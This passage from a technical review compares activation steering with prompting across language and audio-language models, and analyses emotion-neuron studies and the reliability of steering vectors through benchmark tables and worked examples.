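| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.10 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.87 |
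| **Gemma-2-9B** | | | | |
| Prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 1.03 / 0.98 |
| LoRA | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.69 / 0.65 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.30 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 1.18 / 1.13 |

All four methods strengthened the concept about as much in other languages as in English, or more, but they lost more relevance in other languages. On Gemma-2-9B, LoRA lost 0.19 points of relevance in English and 0.51 in other languages, and the mean-difference vector lost 0.38 and 0.67. Prompting lost the least in both settings. A-PSR has the highest harmonic mean in every comparison, but it lost three to five times as much relevance as prompting.

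Fine-tuning beats steering with a vector in some settings and loses to it in others. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on a reasoning test that scores accuracy with a penalty for bias. On Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning scored 98.6 in English and steering scored 95.0. Fine-tuning also led in languages with little training data (70.1 against 65.3), but steering was slightly ahead in languages other than English with plentiful data (85.4 against 84.6).

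Learned methods also need more examples. On Gemma-2-9B, Yang and colleagues cut the training set from 144 examples per concept to as few as 6. The mean-difference vector kept a relatively large share of its full effect, whereas A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more data to get near theirs. A separate test, with five random draws of 24 examples per concept, gave the following gains in the harmonic mean:

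| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With 24 examples, A-PSR no longer beat the prompt on either model. On the larger model, the mean-difference vector beat LoRA, which gives some support to building directions from small contrast sets. On the smaller model, its gain of 0.03 was less than the typical variation between draws (0.04), so the choice of examples mattered as much as the method. The prompt didn't vary between draws because it is written from a description of the concept, without examples.

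Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the same English prompts they later scored, which may have inflated the scores of methods with an adjustable strength. They also put every single-layer vector at layer 20, about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger, and some methods might have done better at another layer. The judge is a more serious weakness in both SteerScope and AxBench. When Wu and colleagues had five people rate steered texts, the judge's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.58. The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.57, so the judge is about as good as a person, but small differences between methods mean little.

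### Exact instructions and tool use

People rarely want a model to work a given concept into its answer. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested tasks closer to ordinary use on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first task, the model had to answer in lower case, in a single sentence, without commas, with a question at the end, or with the exact closing words "Hope this helps!". For steering, the researchers took 1,014 questions with and without the instruction, built vectors from the difference, and applied them to new questions that contained no instruction.

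| Task | Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | Prompting | 95.6% | 90.9% | 89.9% |
| | Best steering method | 39.3% | 28.0% | 34.0% |
| Right first decision about a tool | Prompting | 40.5% | 41.0% | 65.7% |
| | Best steering method | 42.0% | 29.2% | 46.3% |
| Right decision and successful follow-up | Prompting | 24.5% | 20.8% | 45.3% |
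| | Best steering method | 18.3% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| Success over a whole conversation | Prompting | 9.5% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| | Best steering method | 10.5% | 7.0% | 1.2% |

Steering falls far behind on instructions. No steering method produced the fixed closing sentence even once on any of the three models. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness with exact wording, but it is more severe here because the model has to do something specific at one moment and leave the rest of the answer alone. Lower case, which applies to every token, was much easier to steer.

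This test mostly covered simple steering methods, such as mean differences, principal components and SAE features. It did not include A-PSR, any other method that trains on outputs, or fine-tuning. Heyman and Vandeputte's trained interventions came much closer to prompting on a similar set of formatting instructions, so the table shows prompting's lead over the simple methods but probably exaggerates its lead over the best ones.

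The tool-use tasks test AI agents, which are models that can call outside programs. Given a request and a list of tools, the agent should call the right tool, ask for a missing detail, or decline if no tool fits. On Qwen3-8B, steering along a principal component led to the right first decision slightly more often than prompting did. The follow-up measure also requires the agent to make the correct call after the user supplies the missing detail or tool, and prompting scored higher on this measure for every model.

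In the longest test, 600 conversations in which earlier calls affect later ones, the best steering method led on all three models. On Gemma-2-9B it led by only 7 successes to 6. On Qwen3-8B it led 63 to 57, but some of that lead is probably luck, because the 63 comes from the best of five steering methods. The lead of 42 to 28 on Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence. Still, no method made any of these models a dependable agent.

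Prompting has weaknesses too. In the mathematics part of the benchmark, adding an instruction lowered accuracy on 280 test problems from 81.4% to 79.3% on Qwen3-8B and from 50.4% to 47.9% on Gemma-2-9B, while the best vectors raised it by 2.9 and 0.7 points respectively. But when the aim was to shorten the model's reasoning, an instruction cut its length by 30 to 42% and lowered accuracy by three to five points. The largest cut from any vector was 23%, and that vector lowered Llama's accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%.

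### The size and age of the models

The models in these comparisons are small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Most date from 2024, and Qwen3-8B, from 2025, is among the newest. Researchers use them because steering requires open weights and because testing hundreds of concepts with dozens of methods at 14 strengths takes a lot of computation on anything larger. The results may not carry over to the much bigger models that most people use.

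It is hard to guess how these results would change with larger models. Prompting's score on AxBench rose by about half between the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter model, while LoRA's fell slightly, which fits the idea that prompting improves as models get better at following instructions. A-PSR's lead over prompting shrank from 0.14 to 0.05 in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests but grew from 0.10 to 0.15 in SteerScope's English results. Both benchmarks tested only two sizes from one model family, which is too few to establish a trend.

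## Can emotion neurons be steered without naming the emotion?

The comparisons between prompting and steering all started with a named concept. Emotion recognition can't start that way, because the name of the emotion is the answer. Agnostic injection amplifies emotion-sensitive neurons without anyone specifying which emotion applies, in the hope that the model will recognize emotions in new recordings more accurately.

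The idea comes from a study of emotion neurons that Zhao and colleagues presented in July 2026 at ACL, a large conference on language processing. They used three open audio-language models (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3) and three collections of labelled speech. IEMOCAP contains conversations between actors, MELD contains dialogue from a television comedy, and MSP-Podcast contains speech from podcasts. All three include anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. The fifth category is frustration in IEMOCAP and surprise in the other two.

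### Finding the neurons

Zhao and colleagues set aside test clips with equal numbers for each emotion, 1,000 clips each from IEMOCAP and MELD and 2,500 from MSP-Podcast. They ran the unaltered models on the remaining clips and kept only those that the model classified correctly, since its activations on a misread clip might reflect the mistake. For each of these clips they recorded the gate value g of every feed-forward neuron at every token, and then computed two averages for each neuron and each emotion e:

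P(e) = (number of tokens with g > 0) / (number of tokens)

M(e) = (sum of the positive values of g) / (number of tokens)

P measures how often the neuron is active during clips of that emotion, and M also accounts for how strongly it activates. Four rules use these averages to rank neurons.

The frequency rule scores a neuron for an emotion by P(e) alone. The entropy rule rescales the five values of P to sum to 1, calls the results p(e), and prefers neurons with a low value of

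H = −[p(1) log p(1) + … + p(5) log p(5)]

H is zero if the neuron is active for only one emotion and highest if it is equally active for all five. The magnitude rule computes M(e) minus the average of M over the other four emotions. The margin rule computes the highest P minus the second highest, and assigns the neuron only to the emotion with the highest P.

Three imaginary neurons show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose that each has a gate value of 2 whenever it is active.

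| Neuron | Active on angry clips | Active on each other emotion | Frequency | Entropy | Magnitude | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% of tokens | 90% of tokens | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40% of tokens | 10% of tokens | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1% of tokens | never | 0.001 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The frequency rule picks A, which is always active and has nothing to do with anger. The entropy rule picks C, which is perfectly selective but so rarely active that altering it can have little effect. The magnitude and margin rules both pick B.

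For each rule and each emotion, Zhao and colleagues selected the top 0.5% of neurons. As a control, they averaged the results over five random draws of the same number of neurons from all layers. In the case they plotted, a modest number of correct clips gave nearly the same neurons as hundreds. The selected neurons clustered in the first layer, around layers 6 to 8 and around layers 19 to 22.

Labels can identify the clips a model answers correctly, but on those clips the speaker's emotion and the model's answer are the same. A neuron that is active because the speaker sounds angry therefore looks just like one that is active because the model is about to answer "angry".

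### Silencing and amplifying one emotion's neurons

Zhao and colleagues tested the selections by setting the chosen neurons' gate values to zero, or multiplying them by 1 + α, and running the model on the test clips. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three collections, in percentage points, for the two rules that worked.

| Model | Rule | Self-effect of zeroing | Cross-effect of zeroing | Self-effect of amplifying | Cross-effect of amplifying |
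|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Margin | −13.50 | +1.75 | +2.73 | −0.60 |
| | Magnitude | −13.09 | +0.19 | +2.48 | −0.25 |
| Kimi-Audio | Margin | −11.65 | +0.44 | +1.94 | −0.84 |
| | Magnitude | −13.63 | −1.27 | +2.25 | −0.66 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Margin | −14.63 | +0.70 | +3.35 | −0.72 |
| | Magnitude | −15.17 | −1.96 | +2.97 | −0.36 |

(The paper gives −0.39 for Kimi-Audio's last margin figure. That conflicts with the gap of 2.78 between self-effect and cross-effect printed beside it, and the cause seems to be a missing minus sign in the MSP-Podcast results. Restoring the sign gives −0.84.)

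Zeroing neurons gave the clearest result in the study. Zeroing 0.5% of them lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points on the matching emotion and left the other emotions nearly unchanged, while zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by half a point or less on average. As the example suggests, the frequency rule found neurons that matter equally to every emotion or to none. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, zeroing them lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on the matching emotion and 7.3 on the others. Zeroing the neurons chosen by the entropy rule had little effect on two of the models. On Audio Flamingo 3 it lowered accuracy on the matching emotion by 6.5 points, less than half the drop with the margin rule. Selecting more than 0.5% of the neurons made the losses larger but spread them to other emotions.

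The entropy rule can be misleading, as a study of text shows. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy in Llama-3.1-8B to zero. Accuracy rose for five of the six emotions, by as much as 7.9 points for anger. The researchers suspect that the model reroutes the computation when it loses neurons, but the rule itself may be a simpler explanation. As printed, their formula omits the rescaling of the rates, so a neuron that is active at every token for every emotion also gets an entropy of zero and counts as highly specialised.

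To fix this, they selected neurons by the difference in average activation and weakened them gradually instead of silencing them. Accuracy then fell by 8 to 14 points on every emotion. But the procedure widened or deepened the intervention whenever accuracy on a development set failed to fall, so the drop on the test set is partly a result of tuning for one. They also changed the selection rule and the operation at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

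### Why targeted steering does not improve recognition

The gains of 2 to 3 points from amplifying are easy to misread as better emotion recognition, because they leave out the losses on the other four emotions. If an engineer amplified one emotion's neurons on every clip of a balanced test, the change in overall accuracy, averaged over the five possible choices of emotion, would be:

(self-effect + 4 × cross-effect) / 5

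For Audio Flamingo 3 with the margin rule, this is (3.35 − 2.88) / 5, or about +0.1 points. Across the six rows of the table, it ranges from −0.3 to +0.3. So amplifying an emotion's neurons makes the model give that answer more often, but it doesn't make the model better at recognizing emotions overall, because the model loses about as many correct answers on the other emotions as it gains on that one.

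*Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the test on MSP-Podcast speech with α = 0.5 and found the same pattern in newer models. Gemma-4-12B gained 10.5 points on the matching emotion and lost an average of 1.7 on each of the others, for an overall gain of 0.7. MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gained just under 4 points on the matching emotion and about 0.1 overall.

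Zeroing, by contrast, lowers overall accuracy by 1.3 to 4.6 points by the same formula, so the model loses some real information about emotion. But most of the 12-to-15-point drop on the matching emotion probably comes from the model giving that answer less often, which would also explain why the margin rule's cross-effects are slightly positive.

### Three ways to leave the emotion unnamed

Agnostic injection keeps these neuron sets and drops the label at the choosing step. Zhao and colleagues tried three versions.

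2-Pass uses the model's own guess as the label. The model first predicts an emotion ê for the clip without steering. It then answers again with the gate value of every neuron in the set for ê scaled from g to (1 + α)g, as in targeted steering, and this second answer is the final one. The approach borrows from self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

Mix uses the activations themselves to estimate which emotion is present. At each layer it averages the gate values of each emotion's neurons over all tokens, which gives an evidence score q(e). It turns the five scores into weights that sum to 1, and each weight then scales the amplification of that emotion's neurons:

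w(e) = exp(q(e)/τ) / [exp(q(1)/τ) + … + exp(q(5)/τ)]

g′ = (1 + α·w(e))g

The lower the temperature τ, the more strongly Mix favours the emotion with the most evidence. For example, if there are two emotions, with evidence 0.4 for anger and 0.2 for sadness, and τ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, dividing by τ gives 0.8 and 0.4. The exponentials of these are 2.23 and 1.49, which normalise to weights of about 0.60 and 0.40. With α = 0.3, the gate values of the anger neurons rise by 18% and those of the sadness neurons by 12%. At τ = 0.1 the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. If a neuron belongs to the sets for several emotions, Mix applies the largest gain.

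Union multiplies the gate value of every neuron in any of the five sets by 1 + α, without predicting the clip's emotion. It therefore alters up to 2.5% of the neurons in the same way for every clip.

### Results by model and collection

The next table gives the unaltered models' accuracy and the change under each method at α = 1, the highest of the three strengths tested. Zhao and colleagues label their published averages as α = 0.3, but the averages match the individual results for α = 1.

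| Model | Collection | Unaltered | Random neurons | 2-Pass | Mix | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | IEMOCAP | 48.4% | −0.8 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| | MELD | 45.3% | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| | MSP-Podcast | 44.9% | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| | Average | 46.2% | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | IEMOCAP | 64.6% | −1.2 | −4.0 | +0.5 | −3.9 |
| | MELD | 57.4% | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −4.2 |
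| | MSP-Podcast | 47.9% | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| | Average | 56.6% | −0.6 | −2.1 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | IEMOCAP | 59.5% | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| | MELD | 49.4% | −0.7 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| | MSP-Podcast | 51.9% | −0.9 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| | Average | 53.6% | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 |

No method helped all three models. Union was the best method for Audio Flamingo 3 and the worst for Kimi-Audio. Lower steering strengths reduced the losses but did not make the gains reliable. At α = 0.3, Union changed the three models' averages by +0.9, −0.2 and +0.7, in the order of the table.

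Many of these changes are too small to interpret, and a gain of less than a point on one collection is not evidence of a real effect. With about half the answers correct, the standard error of an accuracy score is 1.6 points on 1,000 clips and 1.0 on 2,500. Comparing two runs on the same clips is more precise, because only the clips that switch between right and wrong add noise. If a tenth of the clips switched, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.0 point on 1,000 clips and 0.6 on 2,500, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how many did. Steering random neurons also changed Kimi-Audio's accuracy on IEMOCAP, raising it by 1.6 points at α = 0.3 and lowering it by 1.2 at α = 1, even after averaging over five draws.

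Union's gain for Audio Flamingo 3 on MSP-Podcast, the largest test set, is probably real. It grew with the strength, from 0.5 points at α = 0.1 to 1.1 at 0.3 and 2.1 at 1, while random neurons lowered accuracy slightly. Kimi-Audio's losses of around 4 points under Union are also too large to be due to chance. But an engineer could only learn whether Union would help or hurt a new model by testing it on labelled clips.

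### What could each method have gained?

2-Pass had little chance of helping, because its second run amplifies neurons for whichever emotion the model guessed in the first. If amplification did exactly what it should, the second run would repeat the first run's answers and score the same. The unaltered models are wrong on about 35% to 55% of the clips, depending on the model and the collection, so the second run often amplifies neurons for the wrong emotion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reinforces early mistakes. It surely does, but those answers were already wrong, so reinforcing them does not lower accuracy.

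Accuracy can only change on clips where amplifying the neurons for one emotion moves the answer to a different emotion. On IEMOCAP, Kimi-Audio with 2-Pass gave 40 fewer correct answers per 1,000 at α = 1 and 26 fewer at α = 0.1, where the gate values rose by only a tenth. Either amplifying Kimi-Audio's neurons for an emotion often moves the answer away from that emotion, or something else differed between the two runs, such as the random order of the answer options.

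Mix is better designed in principle, because the evidence scores can contain information that the model's answer doesn't use, but in practice the weights may be almost equal. If one emotion has an evidence score of 0.4 and the other four have 0.2, the weights at τ = 0.5 are 0.27 and 0.18, so Mix at α = 1 raises the gate values by 27% for the favoured emotion and 18% for the rest. That is close to Union at a low strength, and on average Mix at α = 1 did change the three models' accuracy by almost the same amounts (+0.9, −0.1 and +0.7) as Union at α = 0.3. The evidence scores also aren't adjusted for how active each set of neurons usually is, so an emotion whose neurons always have high gate values would get extra weight on every clip. Testing a lower τ would show whether the scores are informative, but the published results cover only τ = 0.5.

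Even if Mix gave all the weight to the correct emotion on every clip, it would only match targeted steering, which gained just 2 to 3 points on average.

### Interference or cancellation

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between targeted steering and agnostic injection to interference between neurons for different emotions. They think these neurons compete to influence the same later computation, so amplifying several sets at once partly cancels their effects and makes the model less decisive. They say their data hint at this, but acknowledge that they did not test it directly.

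Cancellation doesn't require any special interaction, however. If each set of neurons biases the model towards its own emotion, Union pushes towards all five answers at once and should achieve little. On a clip of any emotion, Union amplifies one matching set and four others, so if the separately measured effects add up, accuracy should change by roughly the self-effect plus four times the cross-effect. With the margin rule, the predicted changes are +0.3 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, −1.4 for Kimi-Audio and +0.5 for Audio Flamingo 3. The observed changes at α = 1 were +0.3, −3.2 and +1.0.

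The match is weaker within individual collections. The prediction has the right sign on all three collections for Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, but the wrong sign on all three for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, where Union never changed accuracy by more than a point. The comparison is also rough because the two experiments may have used different strengths and selection rules, and changes in accuracy need not add up exactly. Still, simple addition explains most of the pattern, though not the size of Kimi-Audio's loss, where interference would be worth looking for.

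The experiment that would settle this is one that Zhao and colleagues leave to future work. It amplifies the neurons for two emotions, first separately and then together, and compares the results:

interaction = effect of both − effect of the first − effect of the second

Suppose that on angry clips, amplifying only the anger neurons raises accuracy by 3 points and amplifying only the sadness neurons lowers it by 1. If the effects are independent, amplifying both should raise accuracy by about 2 points. If accuracy instead falls by 1, the interaction is −3 points, which would be interference. Five emotions make only ten pairs, so the experiment would take little compute.

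Work on generated speech offers some indirect evidence that emotion controls are not independent. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) built a steering vector for each of four emotions in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. An automatic classifier rated speech steered towards anger as more happy (0.33) than angry (0.18), and speech steered towards surprise as more happy (0.46) than surprised (0.14). In this test, which used fixed sentences, only sadness scored as high as real recordings of the same emotion, and happiness reached about three-quarters of that level. Overlap between the vectors explains these results. An anger vector built from half of the speakers had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the anger vector from the other half, and 0.60 with their surprise vector. Removing half of the component that the vectors share made the anger vector work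 better and the surprise vector worse.

A classifier trained on Moshi's activations could tell angry, happy and surprised speech apart 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The activations therefore contain information that separates these emotions, but averaging loses much of it. The margin rule may lose less, because it rejects neurons that are equally active for two emotions. However, two neurons that respond to different emotions can still push the later layers in similar directions.

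Combining emotion controls isn't always harmful. In *CoCoEmo*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) add steering vectors for several emotions in a speech synthesiser, weighting each by the share of listeners who heard that emotion in a reference recording. If two of three listeners hear happiness and one hears sadness, happiness gets a weight of 2/3 and sadness 1/3. They report that this controls the proportions of the mixture. Their goal is to produce a mixture, but a recognition test has one correct answer per clip, so a method that strengthens two emotions at once can work for synthesis and still be useless for recognition.

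### Carrying neurons to other recordings

A team without labels for its own recordings could still use neurons found on someone else's. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and the margin rule. They found neurons on one collection of recordings and set them to zero on another, in all six possible directions. Recognition usually fell most for the matching emotion, so the neurons do not just reflect quirks of one collection. The effect was stronger in some directions than in the reverse. Neurons for neutral speech transferred worst, perhaps because a model calls a clip neutral when it finds no evidence of anything else. They tested only zeroing with the borrowed neurons, not agnostic injection, which is the case that matters to a team without labels.

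It is also unclear what the neurons respond to. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that audio-language models rely heavily on the words, make little use of the voice, and perform close to chance when they have only the non-verbal part of speech. Some "anger neurons" might therefore respond to angry words rather than an angry voice.

Experiments with photographs suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues identified the neurons from speech, then set them to zero while the models judged facial expressions. Accuracy on the matching emotion fell by 18.1 points in Gemma-4-12B, 5.3 in MiniCPM-o-4.5 and 7.2 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, while accuracy on the other emotions changed by less than a point on average. Neurons identified from faces also affected speech recognition. A photograph contains no words, so at least some of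 the neurons must respond to something more general than vocabulary.

That could be the emotion itself or the decision to answer "angry", which both tasks share. Zhao and colleagues recognise this possibility for the later layers, where many of the neurons lie. Shuffling the answer options rules out neurons that favour a particular letter or number, but not neurons that represent the choice of "anger" before the model converts that choice into a letter or number. Clips that the model gets wrong would be a useful test. If the anger neurons are active when the model mistakes a sad speaker for an angry one, they track the model's answer rather than the speaker's emotion. An engineer could then probably find them without labels, by sorting clips according to the model's own answers. The neurons would be useful for controlling what the model says, as they are in Zhao and colleagues' work on generated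 speech, but would provide little new information about the speaker.

### Steering towards the task

Another way to steer recognition without naming an emotion is to steer towards the task of recognising emotions. In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played the same clips to a model with two kinds of instruction, some asking for the speaker's emotion and others asking for a different task. Their steering vector was the average difference between the hidden states at the last prompt token under the two kinds of instruction. Because both sets use the same recordings, differences between speakers, words and emotions should cancel out. During testing, they added the vector at one layer to every token, including the audio.

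They tested four emotions on IEMOCAP and averaged the results over three wordings of the prompt.

| Method | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| Vector only | 63.2% | 41.2% |
| Prompt and vector | 74.2% | 45.8% |
| LoRA, without a prompt | 75.3% | 43.9% |

The gain of 4.2 points on Qwen2-Audio is larger than any average gain from agnostic injection, and it nearly matches LoRA trained on the same small set of clips. The vector is the same for every clip, so it cannot favour the correct emotion. Baroudi and colleagues noticed across their tasks that steering made the model less likely to refuse or misunderstand the request. That probably explains much of the gain, and it would also explain why steering helps less when a model already follows the instruction reliably.

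The comparison with agnostic injection is loose, since the models, the number of emotions and the scoring all differ. Baroudi and colleagues measure weighted accuracy, in which common emotions count for more, so a shift towards common answers could account for part of the gain. They checked that a random vector of the same length does not improve transcription, but they don't report the same check for emotion. The method needs no label to choose an emotion for a new clip, but they used labelled training clips to choose the layer and the strength, scoring many combinations.

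## Does a steering effect carry over to other inputs and tasks?

Researchers tune a steering method on one set of examples, but users need it to keep working when the input, speaker, wording of the request, task or model changes. When the task changes from recognising anger to expressing it, for example, steering the same neurons may not make the model sound angry. A method can keep working after one of these changes and fail after another.

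### From one input to the next

An average gain can hide many inputs that move the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this one input at a time. They built contrast vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about a model's opinions and personality, from multiple-choice questions in which one option shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. For each question they took the difference between the raw scores that the model gives the two options before it turns scores into probabilities:

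m = score(option showing the behaviour) − score(other option)

For each question, a line was fitted to m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that question, and a negative slope means it does the opposite. In several datasets, almost half of the slopes were negative. The average gain can still be positive. For example, if a vector raises m by 3 on six questions and lowers it by 2 on four others, the average gain is 1.

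Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the option showing the behaviour was "A", others when it was "B", and there was a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the training examples to prevent this, but the bias remained because it affects how easily steering moves the model towards an answer, not which answer the model prefers before steering. Roughly the same behaviours were easy or hard to steer in two quite different models, so the difficulty seems to depend mostly on the behaviour and its dataset.

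In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked in the examples used to build a steering vector for signs that it would be unreliable. They tested 36 datasets of such examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Two measures predicted which datasets would give poor results.

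Whether a steering vector carries over depends partly on how well the differences between paired activations agree in direction. Suppose that three pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 1). The steering vector is their average, (3, 0.33), which is nearly as long as each difference and has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with all three. If the last difference were (−3, 1) instead, the average would shrink to (1, 0.33), and its cosine similarity with that difference would be −0.8. The vector would then probably push inputs similar to that pair the wrong way. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, checks for such disagreement by dividing the average length of the differences by the length of the vector. In the example, this ratio rises from 1.05 to 3. In the thesis, it was about 2 for the behaviours that steered best and above 4 for those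 that steered worst.

The other measure is how cleanly the two groups of examples separate along the vector. Each activation gets a position on the line through the two group averages, and the separation is

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ is 1 and many examples of the behaviour fall in the same range as the counterexamples.

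These measures are more useful for diagnosing unreliable steering than for fixing it. Braun and colleagues built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some with worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour could be almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, but no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the rest. According to the thesis, adding an instruction or examples made the differences agree much more closely but didn't make steering more reliable. The differences probably agreed because they all reflected the same instruction. High agreement is therefore informative only when an engineer compares behaviours using the same kind of prompt.

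Both measures also need labelled pairs, and they predict which behaviours will be unreliable but not which inputs. The evidence comes from one 2023 model and multiple-choice answers. Emotion steering may still fit the same pattern, since Kuli's anger vectors from two halves of the speakers agreed only partly, and anger was one of the emotions that steered badly.

*Look Before You Steer* tests whether the closeness of an SAE feature's decoder direction to its nearest neighbours in the SAE predicts how the feature responds to steering. This closeness can be measured without running the model. Among features related to refusal, those with closer neighbours tended to need less strength to raise the refusal rate by 10 points. The rank correlation was −0.55 at best, in Gemma-2-9B, and no stronger than −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, closeness predicted whether a feature responded but not how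 much strength it needed. Close neighbours probably matter because pushing the hidden state by α along one direction also moves it by about αc along a neighbour whose cosine similarity with that direction is c. If so, the features that need the least strength may also be the least specific, but the paper leaves side effects for later work.

### Which tasks improve

Whether steering helps also depends on the task. In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) tested 18 tasks on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The model first answers a set of training questions. In one version of the method, the vector is the average activation for the correct answers minus the average for the wrong answers the model chose. If the model answers that the capital of France is London, the method compares the question followed by "Paris" with the same question followed by "London". The method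 uses labeled answers both to build the vector and to search for the best layer and strength, so Cui and Chen's description of it as needing no human intervention is true only of the prompts.

The strongest versions raised accuracy by an average of 10.1 points on ten tests of social bias, 5.2 on three tests of moral judgement, and 34.8 on two tests of truthfulness and sycophancy. Accuracy did not reliably improve on two sets of school science questions and the LSAT, a law-school admission test. One model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, improved on all three, while the other two models showed negligible or mixed changes.

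Cui and Chen point out that adding a fixed vector amounts to changing one constant term in the model, which may explain why the effect varies by task. In many of the bias questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, so a constant push towards caution will fix many answers at once. Science questions have no such common answer, and neither does emotion recognition, where the right answer changes from clip to clip. A request for a sad voice, however, needs the same push throughout. This fits the finding that amplifying one emotion's neurons made the model choose that emotion more often but hardly changed its overall accuracy.

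The gains on bias also depended partly on the answer format. When Cui and Chen removed the answer options and had GPT-4o grade the free-form answers, steering still helped on all ten tests, but accuracy was lower than with the options.

### Changed wording

Tan and colleagues also tested vectors built from plain prompts on prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the plain prompts mostly kept working, though less well on average, especially in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt. This is a problem because people use steering to get behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

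Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They chose one steering strength for each method on separate calibration questions and kept it fixed while they changed the prompt. They added a role or preamble, reframed the question, or encoded it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The table gives the average probability of the intended answer, first without steering and then, in the columns to the right, with an ordinary contrast vector.

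| Behaviour and model | Unsteered, plain prompt | Plain prompt | Role | Reframed | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Refusal, Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Adding a role removed more than half of the gain on hallucination in Llama-2-7B-Chat but slightly helped on refusal, so the effect of wording is hard to predict.

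The Base64 results are probably not as bad as they look. Every score is near 0.5, which is what a model would get by guessing between two options, and models of this size may be unable to read the encoded question. Ding and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the worst score under changed prompts by the score on plain prompts, without accounting for how the unsteered model does on the same changed prompts. In their summary on refusal, which covers two methods and four models, only the contrast vector on Gemma-7B passed. Its score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, a ratio of 0.83, while the score for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.77 to 0.51, a ratio of 0.66. Both ended near 0.5, and Gemma passed because it had started closer to that level, so a method with no effect could also pass. The role and reframing results are better evidence of brittleness, and they are mixed.

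Steering can make a model less sensitive to how a prompt is worded. When Baroudi and colleagues steered Qwen2-Audio towards transcribing speech, transcription quality varied about half as much between prompts. Directions taken from either of two collections of recordings, LibriSpeech and CommonVoice, also worked almost as well on the other. The model already transcribes well, so the vector only has to get it to do so.

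### Emotion neurons in generated speech

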